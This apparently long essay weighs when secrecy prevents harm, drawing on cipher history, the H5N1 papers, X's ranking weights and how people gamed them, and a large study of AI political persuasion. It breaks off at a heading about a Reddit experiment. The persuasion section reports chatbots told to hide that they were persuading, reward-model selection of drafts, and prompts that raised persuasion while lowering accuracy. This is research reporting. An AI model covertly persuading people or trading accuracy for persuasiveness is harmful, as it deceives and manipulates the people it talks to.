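Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was harder to establish. Among 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing also paid for a huge amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

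None of this measures how many attacks the delay prevented. Anthropic's figure of 10,000 counts flaws that partners found, and a flaw stays dangerous until users install the patch. Measuring the benefit would require knowing how many of those flaws attackers would have used during the nine weeks, and how many the partners closed first. The restriction limited scrutiny less than secrecy usually does, because Anthropic let a government institute test the model and publish the results. Other researchers had to rely on published scores and the partners' own accounts.

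### Two secrets about ciphers

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had designed in consultation with the National Security Agency (NSA). The government published the cipher but not the reasoning behind its S-boxes, the small tables that scramble the data. Some academics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables.

The explanation emerged more than a decade later, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis around 1990. An attacker using this technique encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the outputs. Output differences that appear more often than they would by chance reveal information about the key. The technique broke several other ciphers easily, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. The attack on the full cipher needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages,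 about 140 trillion, and many small changes to the tables made DES much weaker.

In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the original IBM team, revealed that the team had known of the technique by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. IBM and the NSA had discussed publication and decided that explaining the design would reveal the technique, which worked against many ciphers, and that the United States would then lose its advantage over other countries.

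This secret lasted about 16 years. DES users were safer than they knew during that time, because the designers had built the defence into a product anyone could use. Other designers didn't have this knowledge. The Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and differential attacks broke it within a few years. Whether FEAL's weakness counts as a harm or a success of secrecy depends on which country's messages one wanted to protect. Public information does not show how much the NSA gained from the technique.

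The weakness that eventually broke DES, its short 56-bit key, was always public. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American cryptographers, warned that a large organization could build a machine to try every key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built one for less than $250,000 and found a key in about two and a half days. Outsiders could give this warning because they knew the key length, but they could only guess about the tables.

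The radio standard TETRA turned out much worse. Police forces, emergency services, railways and power companies use it in more than 100 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) introduced it in 1995 and gave the details of its encryption only to manufacturers and others who signed confidentiality agreements. In 2023 three researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue published their findings after extracting the ciphers from a radio. One cipher, TEA1, officially used an 80-bit key but cut it down internally to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, which ordinary computing hardware could try in minutes. A full 80-bit key would allow roughly 280 trillion times as many.

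ETSI denied that this was a backdoor and said the design reflected the export rules of the time. Some people outside ETSI had known for years that the encryption was weak. An Italian manufacturer that wanted to sell TETRA radios to Iran reassured American officials that the encryption used less than 40 bits, according to a 2006 US diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks later published. Many organizations that bought the radios had no way to learn how weak the encryption was.

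Nobody knows how often criminals or spies took advantage of TEA1, since listening to a radio leaves no trace. The researchers used coordinated disclosure, telling the Dutch government's cyber security centre about their findings in December 2021 and waiting until July 2023 to go public, so that operators could update their equipment or add another layer of encryption. After 28 years in which independent experts could not properly examine the TETRA ciphers, ETSI decided later in 2023 to publish them, along with new ones.

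### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That year two teams prepared papers on versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic.

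In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board wanted responsible scientists to receive the full version privately, but officials could not find a workable way to do that. They would have had to decide who qualified in every country where the virus circulated, then trust all the recipients to keep the secret. The outline was also already public, because Fouchier had described the results at a conference in Malta that September.

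In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the US board examined revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The revised papers explained the risks more clearly, including that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died from it. The board also heard more about how the results could help countries watch for dangerous strains. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June after the Dutch government granted an export licence.

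No attack or outbreak has been traced to the papers. This is weak evidence that publication was safe, because either would be very rare in any case, and a single one could kill millions of people. The benefits are also uncertain. Public health laboratories added the findings to the lists of genetic changes they watch for in wild strains, but critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that these changes poorly predicted which strain would cause a pandemic. It is hard to name a vaccine or an early warning that exists only because *Science* and *Nature* printed the full methods.

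Leaving out the methods would not have reduced the risk of an accident in the two laboratories that already had the viruses. Flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work in January 2012, and the pause lasted about a year. From 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding some research that could make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. Those measures applied to the laboratories' own work, although publication could still affect the risk indirectly by encouraging more laboratories to try it.

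### The graphite measurements

The physicists who kept quiet about uranium in 1940 provide the strongest case for secrecy, though their first attempt had failed. Early in 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, asked colleagues abroad not to publish on whether splitting a uranium atom releases enough neutrons to split others, which would make a chain reaction possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, which was outside the agreement, published anyway, and that was enough to defeat it. Within days of the group's second paper, in April, German scientists wrote to their government about the possibility of nuclear explosives.

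The next secret was narrower, a figure for how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that uses natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Szilard and Enrico Fermi found at Columbia University that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a cheap form of carbon, could work. Fermi was inclined to publish the figure, but Szilard objected, and George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, decided they should keep it secret.

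That year the physicist Gregory Breit also persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. Journals printed some of the withheld papers after the war with their original submission dates, so the authors kept the credit. The voluntary arrangement held because the scientists feared Germany and there were few enough of them to ask.

In January 1941, Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in graphite in Heidelberg and got a figure that was too high, probably because of impurities. The German project relied instead on heavy water, a scarce moderator that came mainly from one plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers later attacked. Germany never built a working reactor. In the traditional account, which Richard Rhodes tells in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, the secrecy of Columbia's graphite measurements kept German scientists from correcting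 the mistake.

The historian Mark Walker gives it much less importance. Walker writes that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out in 1941 that impurities had distorted such measurements, and that the army knew sufficiently pure graphite could work. Officials judged that this graphite would cost too much to make, and Norwegian heavy water seemed easier to get. In early 1942 the army also concluded that nuclear weapons would not decide the war in time, so it kept its project small, while the American project grew to employ more than 100,000 people.

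Both accounts fit the fact that Germany did not use graphite. If Rhodes is right, the secret blocked the cheapest route to a reactor for the whole war. If Walker is right, it may have delayed the German scientists by about a year on a question that their government then decided on other grounds. Even Rhodes's account falls well short of showing that secrecy stopped a German bomb, since a reactor was only the first step towards one. But the decision was sensible even if it made little difference, because the physicists gave up very little by waiting and had good reason in 1940 to think that the danger was enormous.

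Secrecy can also draw attention to what it is meant to hide, a danger Bostrom described. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the United States must be working on a bomb.

Secrecy did not restrain the people who had the knowledge. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Two months earlier, scientists in Chicago had urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. Their memorandum, the Franck Report, was secret, so the public could not discuss it until after the war.

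### What the successes had in common

| Secret | How long it lasted | What the holders did in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | About 16 years | Built a defence into DES |
| Weak key in TEA1 | 28 years for the public, 11 at most for some governments | Went on selling the radios |
| Details of the H5N1 papers | About six months | Revised the papers |
| Graphite measurements | About a year, or the whole war | Built reactors and then bombs |
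| Mythos Preview | Nine weeks until a filtered model of its class | Searched for flaws and began to patch them |

How long a secret was kept is a poor guide to its value, since the longest-kept one here did the most harm to the people who relied on it. DES and TETRA differ mainly in what insiders did with their knowledge. IBM used it to strengthen DES, while the people who knew TEA1 was weak left TETRA users relying on it. Delaying disclosure helps only to the extent that someone who can reduce the danger knows about it and acts.

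How easily others can get the same information also matters. Establishing the graphite figure took rare skills and very pure material, and the few people who knew it had a common enemy. Anyone who bought a TETRA radio had a device that contained the cipher. Too many people already knew the outline of the H5N1 research, and too many others had a reasonable claim to the details, for it to stay secret.

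Software has the most reliable arrangement because people who find flaws don't have to trust the vendor's motives. The vendor gets time to fix a flaw before it becomes public, but the finder can end that period by publishing. In the other four cases, outsiders had no such power while the secret lasted, although the Midnight Blue researchers gained it by reverse-engineering a radio.

An unpublished training method is somewhat like the graphite figure, as long as rivals would struggle to find it. A feed-ranking system that millions of people already use is closer to TETRA, but a similar fault could be much harder for auditors to find. The Dutch researchers could buy a radio and take it apart, whereas the ranking system runs on the company's own servers.

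## Does hiding how a feed is ranked prevent abuse?

Companies that rank content have a good reason to keep their methods secret. Once people know what a ranking rewards, they produce more of it, whether or not it still indicates quality. Early search engines ranked a page partly by how often it contained the searcher's words, so spammers filled pages with repeated words, sometimes in white text on a white background. In 1998 Google's founders published a better measure, PageRank, which counts the links to a page and gives more weight to links from pages that many others link to. Spammers responded with link farms, groups of websites that exist only to link to one another. Google has since added many other signals and keeps most of the details secret.

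This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. The equivalents of link farms on a social network are purchased likes, groups of accounts that agree to reply to each other, and posts designed to start arguments. If a platform publishes exactly how much each reaction counts, the people who do these things might benefit most.

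### What makes a formula easy to game

Someone who wants a higher rank looks for the signal that adds the most to the score for the least money or effort. Suppose a feed gave a post 0.5 points for each like it received and 13.5 for each reply, and a seller of fake reactions charged 1 cent per like and 5 cents per reply. A cent would buy 0.5 points in likes or 2.7 in replies. A buyer who knew the weights would choose replies and get 5.4 times as many points for the same money.

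A buyer who didn't know the weights could learn as much by spending a few dollars on each kind of engagement and comparing view counts. Swire thought this sort of cheap probing weakens secrecy.

Real engagement formulas are harder to exploit than this one, because their weights multiply predicted reactions rather than actual ones. A thousand fake replies would help a post only if they raised the number of replies the model predicts from real people; they wouldn't add 13,500 points directly. A spammer can't learn how to raise that prediction from the weights alone.

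Gaming is easier when the poster controls the signal. Anyone can answer comments on their own posts or pay for a subscription that increases reach. How fast the platform can respond also matters. In his analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan argues that the risk of gaming is not in principle a reason for secrecy, since platforms can detect gaming and make their algorithms more resistant to it. He adds that this was "easier said than done" at Twitter, which had let many engineers go.

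### Scoring a post with the 2023 weights

Twitter's release of 31 March 2023 tested this argument. Narayanan thought the most important part was the engagement formula, which no major platform had published before. The main weights below come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and ernests' *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. The two posts and their probabilities are invented.

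| Predicted reaction | Weight | Holiday photo: chance | Points | Provocative question: chance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 3% | 0.405 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.1% | 0.075 | 0.8% | 0.600 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.3% | −0.222 |
| Report | −369 | 0.001% | −0.004 | 0.02% | −0.074 |
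| **Total** | | | **0.162** | | **0.734** |

The question scores about four and a half times as much as the photo, although the viewer is much less likely to like it and 20 times as likely to report it. Most of its score comes from the chance that the author will join the conversation. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) describes how replying to comments came to look like a "cheat code" for visibility in 2023. This tactic took little effort and was legitimate, and it's hard to call it abuse unless the author was provoking people to get the replies.

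Press accounts disagree about the weights. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported an early reading in which a reply was worth 27 retweets. With the weights in the table, a reply is worth 27 likes but 13.5 retweets. The early figure may come from an older version of the file, which Narayanan noted Twitter had already changed once, or someone may have confused likes with retweets.

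Tsai, in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, quotes another widely shared list, which gave likes a boost of 30, retweets 20 and replies 1. Those numbers probably belong to a different part of the system. *Twitter Algorithm Review*, by pashanomics, points out that Twitter used a "light ranker" as well as the "heavy ranker" that applied the main formula, and that the two could value the same reaction differently. People who followed the list Tsai quotes would have tried to get likes, which the main formula valued least of the positive reactions in the table.

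### What outsiders found in the code

Readers of the code learned that Twitter multiplied a post's score by two to four if its author was a paying subscriber. Narayanan warned against assuming that these posts therefore reached two to four times as many people. A higher score brings a post more viewers, and their reactions change its later scores, so only Twitter could measure the full effect, and only if it had run an A/B test.

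Twitter's published code also contained labels for whether an author was Elon Musk, a Republican or a Democrat. Such labels can change a ranking or simply let engineers measure how a group's posts perform. Twitter said it used these only for statistics, but in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research later took them as evidence of preferential treatment. An auditor couldn't tell from the labels' names which was true, and would have to see which posts reached people.

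Twitter's released code was little help with that. In *Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers, jeers, confusion* (Robison, 2023), an experienced programmer said that without the trained models the release was "all hat and no cattle". CSMaP's *Twitter's transparency theater* called the release a distraction from the closing of Twitter's API. *Engagement Weight Calculator* (ernests) explains that even the published engagement weights were not guaranteed to stay current, because the code let the company change them without publishing anything new.

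The most serious accusation that publication helped attackers concerns CVE-2023-29218, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, a group of accounts could together lower another account's reputation score by unfollowing, muting, blocking and reporting it. The entry appeared on 3 April, three days after the release, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

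According to the entry, people exploited the flaw in March and April 2023. Twitter published its code on the last day of March, so the March attacks either began within hours of publication or, more likely, predated it. Organized groups had blocked and reported their enemies for years without seeing any code. Publication may have encouraged more groups to do so, but the entry includes no count of attacks before or after. Publication also gave the targets an explanation of how such campaigns might reduce their reach.

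Twitter replied that letting these actions affect ranking was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability". A coordinated disclosure deadline gives a software company a reason to issue a patch, but this flaw was already public, and Twitter could decline to treat it as a vulnerability.

### The releases of 2026

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish the code of X's new algorithm within seven days and to repeat this every four weeks, with notes for developers. The first version appeared on 20 January in the public repository xai-org/x-algorithm.

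| Release | What X added | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2023 | Code and, separately, ranking weights | Trained models, data, most code for detecting rule-breaking |
| 20 January 2026 | Code for a new ranker | Ranking weights, trained model, training data, advertising code |
| 15 May 2026 | A version of the pipeline that outsiders can run, and some advertising code | Ranking weights |
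| 13 August 2026 | Ranking weights and rules that limit a post's visibility | The live trained model, instructions for AI classifiers, some cut-offs |

The new ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, adapted from xAI's language model Grok-1. X's engineers wrote that they had removed every hand-designed feature. The January version predicted 15 reactions to each post, including likes, replies, blocks and reports, and combined the predictions using weights. PPC Land noted that X had not said whether a like had a weight of 0.1, 1 or 10.

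X said it had withheld the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and objected that such releases create "a pretense that they're being transparent", since people might believe they could use the code to audit X when they could not. He also worried that neural networks were taking over decisions that even X's engineers might not understand.

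Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, simulates social networks to test alternative ways of ranking. He couldn't reproduce X's feed because he had the code but not "the model that you need to run the algorithm". Lazzaroni also told Engadget that the 2023 system scored posts by their real numbers of likes and shares, whereas the new one used predictions. This overstates the difference, because Narayanan's account shows that the 2023 weights multiplied predicted probabilities too. The larger change in January was that X stopped publishing the weights.

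Musk admitted that the algorithm was "dumb" but said, "at least you can see us struggle to make it better in real-time". He added that no other large social network was doing this. Musk was right that X published more code than its rivals, but outsiders could see that work only if X published updates. Four updates were due by mid-May. A copy of the repository, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), shows three sets of changes, including the original, so X had published at most two updates by the time of its May release.

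TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk made a bigger promise in July, saying X would publish all its code after a security review and invite third parties to check that it matched the live system. Publishing code can't prove that match, since a company can publish one version and run another. PPC Land found that X had described the January code as "representative" of its internal model apart from some changes for scale.

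Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X released the weights on 13 August. X said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves whether it was limiting their reach. According to Social Media Today, it also began testing a tool that lets some users download the labels it has put on their posts. The tool may help ordinary users more than the code does, because someone who suspects X of hiding their posts wants to know about their own account.

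Updates then became more frequent than Musk had promised. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows each release, lists changes in late September, mid-October, early November, twice more in November and around the start of December. In that time the weight for a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 to −55.72. An outsider could not have followed such changes in 2023 or during the first half of 2026.

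### What people did with the weights

Withholding the weights in January made advice on exploiting the algorithm less reliable, but people still gave it and followed it. As soon as the code came out, X users posted long threads of advice. One that told people to start conversations got more than 350,000 views, and others recommended video or sticking to a single topic. Thickstun said these users "can't possibly draw those conclusions" from what X had published. VentureBeat told businesses to get employees to react to company announcements within the first ten minutes, to "artificially spike the velocity signal".

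The weights released in August gave people writing guides to X real numbers to use. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, lists the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for a report. On the day of the release, Malk told readers in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that sharing a link was worth 40 likes and that a single report could destroy a post. Two weeks later, Houghton (2026) published *X Opens Algorithm*, a guide for the music industry that covered video, chains of replies and penalties for links.

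Much of this advice repeated the mistake of treating each weight as the number of points a post gains or loses per action. A popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes came from dividing the weight for reports, 234, by the weight for likes, 0.5. But the formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take that action. If the model puts the chance of a report at 1 in 10,000, the post loses 0.0234 points, which is what it would gain from a 4.7% chance of a like. The weight for reports is large because reports are rare. X added a long comment to the code to explain this.

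Fears about organized reporting involve the same mistake. This formula never counts reports, so a hundred hostile ones do not subtract 23,400 points from a post. They could still lead the model to predict more reports, or trigger a separate moderation system, so *A Like Is Worth 0.5* does not claim that reporting campaigns don't work.

Some details look more useful to a spammer than the weights. The August code could lift a post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in a feed. X presumably wanted to give new users a chance, but a spammer could open many accounts and hope some of their posts get the same boost. The code also raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and viewer follow each other. That encourages people to trade follows, although the extra weight applies only when they see each other's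 posts.

X later acted against some of these tactics. Mick writes that on 19 November, 14 weeks after the weights came out, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. By early December the system was checking the labels of the top 200 candidates for each feed. According to X's description, a post labelled as reply bait gets no points for predicted replies, although Mick could not confirm that the final switch was on. A check for "copy link bait" also appears in the code. It looks as though people had been asking readers to copy links, as Malk's advice would suggest, though X may have planned the check anyway.

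This fits the prediction that publishing weights would cause a limited amount of manipulation that a platform can counter centrally, but the support is weak because nobody in these accounts measured how much manipulation there was. X offers an unusually good chance to find out, since it published weights in 2023, withheld its new system's weights from January to August 2026, and then published those too. A researcher could compare spam, purchased engagement and reply bait across those periods, but would need X's own records and have to account for other changes to the platform.

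In January, X said that publishing the weights was a security risk, but seven months later it published them, and it kept releasing new values while it was adding defences against bait. Perhaps its engineers had found that they could cope, or perhaps Musk wanted the publicity enough to accept more spam. Either way, the security risk was not enough to make X keep the weights secret.

The case for secrecy is stronger for the parts that X still hides. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August code, reports that X left out the instructions given to its AI classifiers and some rule files, and replaced several severity cut-offs with the number 9.99. A spammer who had a classifier's instructions and a similar language model could test thousands of messages privately and send only those that passed. Without the instructions, the spammer has to test on X itself, where the company can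 learn from each failure and remove the account.

### An experiment that did not need the code

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured how the feed affected its users. The four economists ran their experiment without X's cooperation in the United States between July and September 2023, a few months after Twitter released its code.

X let users choose between "For you", the algorithmic feed, and "Following", which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The survey company YouGov recruited people who used X at least several times a month. Researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who completed the opening survey, 4,965 also completed the final one.

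About 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one in which some chronological-feed users switched the algorithm on and another in which some algorithmic-feed users switched it off. The rest of each group kept their usual feed. The table gives the differences between switchers and non-switchers, expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

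| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

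Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except the one in the last row, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Among those who switched the algorithm on, 40.9% had a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

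The explanation came mostly from a Chrome extension that participants could install for extra pay. It saved the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. X can keep its ranking model on its own servers, but it has to send the chosen posts to the user's computer, where other software can record them with the user's permission. The extension was run by 784 people at the start and 599 at the end, and it collected 268,532 posts from each feed.

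The algorithmic feed had fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological feed (11% against 27%) and more from political activists (27% against about 22%). It also had more conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%) and slightly more liberal ones (33% against 32%), so the algorithm moderately favoured conservative content. The labels found in the code could not have established this, and the experiment can't show whether anyone intended it. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar tilt on Twitter long before Musk bought it, so a rule written for Musk is unlikely to explain all of it.

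The team also collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. This may be why switching the algorithm off had no effect, since users keep following the accounts it introduced them to. It may also help explain why researchers working with Meta found no political effect in 2020, when they switched the algorithm off for people who already used it.

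The evidence for the main effect is weaker than the full sample size suggests, because only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed. The plausible range for their overall shift in views runs from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations. They had chosen an unusual setting and may react differently from other users. The shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test differences between political groups reliably.

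Working without X's cooperation limited the study. The researchers had to rely on most participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on their assigned setting, and about 85% said they had. With X's help, the team could have recorded this directly and studied many more people. X could also have changed its algorithm halfway through without telling the researchers. But X could not choose the question, stop publication or decide who took part.

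The researchers could not have obtained these results from Twitter's code, even if the company had also published the trained model and its data. A perfect copy of the feed would show which posts people received, but not how seven weeks of those posts affected their views. The researchers used the setting to vary the real feed and the extension to see which posts people received.

### Changing the feed from outside

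In a 2025 study in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds after X had selected the posts but before they appeared on the screen. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts, and the extension moved them up or down. The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign and involved 1,256 people.

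Moving these posts changed how warmly people felt about the opposing party by a little more than two points on a 100-point scale. People who saw fewer of them became warmer, and people who saw more became colder. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on polarization, but they tested a different change. They replaced X's whole algorithm with a chronological feed, which changes many kinds of content at once, while Piccardi's team moved only one kind, chosen because it seemed likely to affect hostility.

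The method lets auditors test a different ranking on real users, an ability companies have usually kept for themselves. If X said that it could not reduce hostility without ruining the feed, researchers could test that claim. They could only test it on volunteers who use X in a desktop browser, while many people use it mainly on their phones. A company can also redesign its website so that an extension stops working.

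Weights and audits are most useful together. The Stanford-led study of outrage on X appeared in August 2026, within days of the new weights. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) quotes co-author Ziv Epstein, who traced the problem to the kinds of engagement X rewards. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports that X's former head of product blamed the model that predicts replies and said the company had since changed it. Outsiders could now see from the weights that X gave a predicted reply ten times the weight of a like, but they would need another audit to find out whether the change had worked.

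Published weights can also show when a company changes its priorities. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter did not seem to reward lingering over a post, since people often stare at things they would never recommend. The August 2026 formula gave 0.004 points for each second that a viewer was expected to spend. Ten extra seconds would count as much as an 8-percentage-point rise in the chance of a like. A spammer can learn little from this except that holding attention raises a post's score, but an auditor can use it to look for a specific effect.

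### Which secrets were worth keeping

Secrecy seems most worthwhile for the spam classifiers, since spammers can use the exact instructions and cut-offs to avoid detection. But it also limits auditors' scrutiny, and X can use the same classifiers to hide lawful posts without telling anyone. Letting users see the labels on their own posts restores some of that scrutiny without giving spammers a copy of the classifier to test posts against.

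People trying to game the feed want the ranking weights as well, but they misread them. They can also partly work them out by experiment, and they were giving each other advice even when X withheld them. Narayanan regards this kind of information as an essential part of transparency for auditors, and he notes that a company can publish it without releasing code. The weights don't show what people saw, however. Gauthier's and Piccardi's teams collected that information from users' browsers, and neither needed X to publish a formula that a spammer could exploit.

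X's choice in January 2026 was therefore poor for scrutiny. The company published thousands of details about software design but withheld the weights, from which outsiders could have learned what it had decided to reward. The experiment that revealed most about the feed's effects depended on a menu setting that X could remove at any time.

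## Does withholding persuasion research keep persuasive AI out of use?

Persuasion seemed to offer the strongest case for withholding, but secrecy gains time only if abusers would struggle to discover the techniques themselves.

### The largest experiment

The most extensive evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in the UK with 76,977 participants, a total that counts repeat participants each time they took part. Each participant rated a political position from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models and then rated the position again. The models argued for positions on 707 issues and were instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. The team compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive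 conversation.

To build the reward model, the team cut 56,283 conversations into fragments that stopped after the first turn, the second turn and so on. The team then trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In later experiments, this model chose among 12 or 20 drafts at every turn, and the chatbot itself was not trained.

Choosing among drafts helps only if they differ. If their persuasiveness followed a bell curve and the reward model ranked them perfectly, the best of 12 would be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 about 1.9. When the drafts are nearly alike, the standard deviation is small, and so is the gain. The reward model added 2.3 points to open models but only 0.6 to commercial ones, and the team suggests this may be because commercial models' training makes their answers more consistent.

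The table compares the techniques. Effects on opinion are in points on the 100-point scale, and effects on accuracy are in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on opinion shift | Effect on share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.6 | Positive among models with the same post-training |
| OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
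| Reward model, on open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating successful conversations, on open models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
| Personalizing the arguments | +0.4 | – |

Personalization never added more than a point of persuasion, even when the model knew a person's age, party and reasons for their view. Some techniques that human canvassers use, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The number of checkable claims in a conversation best predicted success, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

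The prompts and post-training that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, but larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones with the same post-training. AISI suggests that a chatbot that supplies a lot of information may run out of reliable facts and use less reliable ones. When the team told one Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods therefore seem to be more a side effect than the source of the persuasion, and a chatbot that made only true claims might be just as persuasive.

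### What a copier gets

Anyone can download Llama-8B and run it on a laptop, where no company's safeguards apply. According to the study's preprint, adding a reward model raised Llama-8B's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched GPT-4o. That gain would give a propagandist with a modest budget good reason to be interested in the method.

Hackenburg and colleagues published their analysis code, summary data and persuasion prompts. They kept the raw conversations private to protect participants, and did not give safety as a reason. Others can't download the reward model either, because it is a version of GPT-4o that runs on OpenAI's servers.

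A copier would find these parts the hardest to replace. Conversations in the study averaged nine minutes, so 56,283 of them would take about 8,400 hours of participants' time. At an assumed £10 an hour, that would cost about £84,000, which a political party or a state agency could afford but most lone scammers could not. A copier would also have to train the reward model. OpenAI could refuse to train one for persuasion, though the copier could then try an open model, perhaps with worse results.

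However, prompting a model to supply facts and evidence increased persuasion about as much as the reward model did, so someone who copies only that prompt may get a similar gain without any training. More recent tests suggest that the prompt helps some models much more than others.

Withholding the paper would probably not have delayed a capable abuser for long, because little in it was hard to think of. By 2021 OpenAI had described using a reward model to pick the best of many drafts, and backing up arguments with facts is a much older technique. The new part was the evidence about which techniques work. That evidence can save an abuser from wasting effort on personal data or imitation, but a group that can reach enough people can learn the same thing by testing different messages.

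Secrecy would have most hindered people who can follow a published method but can't run such tests. They are also the people most likely to use a commercial chatbot without modifying it.

### An unannounced change in GPT-4o

In the spring of 2025, someone who wanted a more persuasive chatbot did not need any research, because OpenAI had already made one. In the third experiment, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. When compared directly, the two versions differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the team expected from training a model with 100 times as much computing power.

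OpenAI had not told users that the new version was more persuasive, and may not have known. When the team told this version to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, and only 62% of its claims were accurate. Perhaps OpenAI had trained it to give fuller answers, which also made it more persuasive, but nobody outside the company can check.

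The result shows that secrecy about the training failed to keep the added persuasiveness from abusers, who could use the product itself. The secrecy may have protected OpenAI's lead over rivals that wanted to copy the training. Both versions had instructions to persuade, so the result does not show that ChatGPT was changing the politics of people who asked it unrelated questions.

The outside team needed only access to both versions and enough paid participants to detect the difference. OpenAI could have run the same comparison and published the two scores without revealing how it trained either model. That would have warned users and regulators while giving almost no help to anyone trying to copy the training method.

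### The experiment on Reddit

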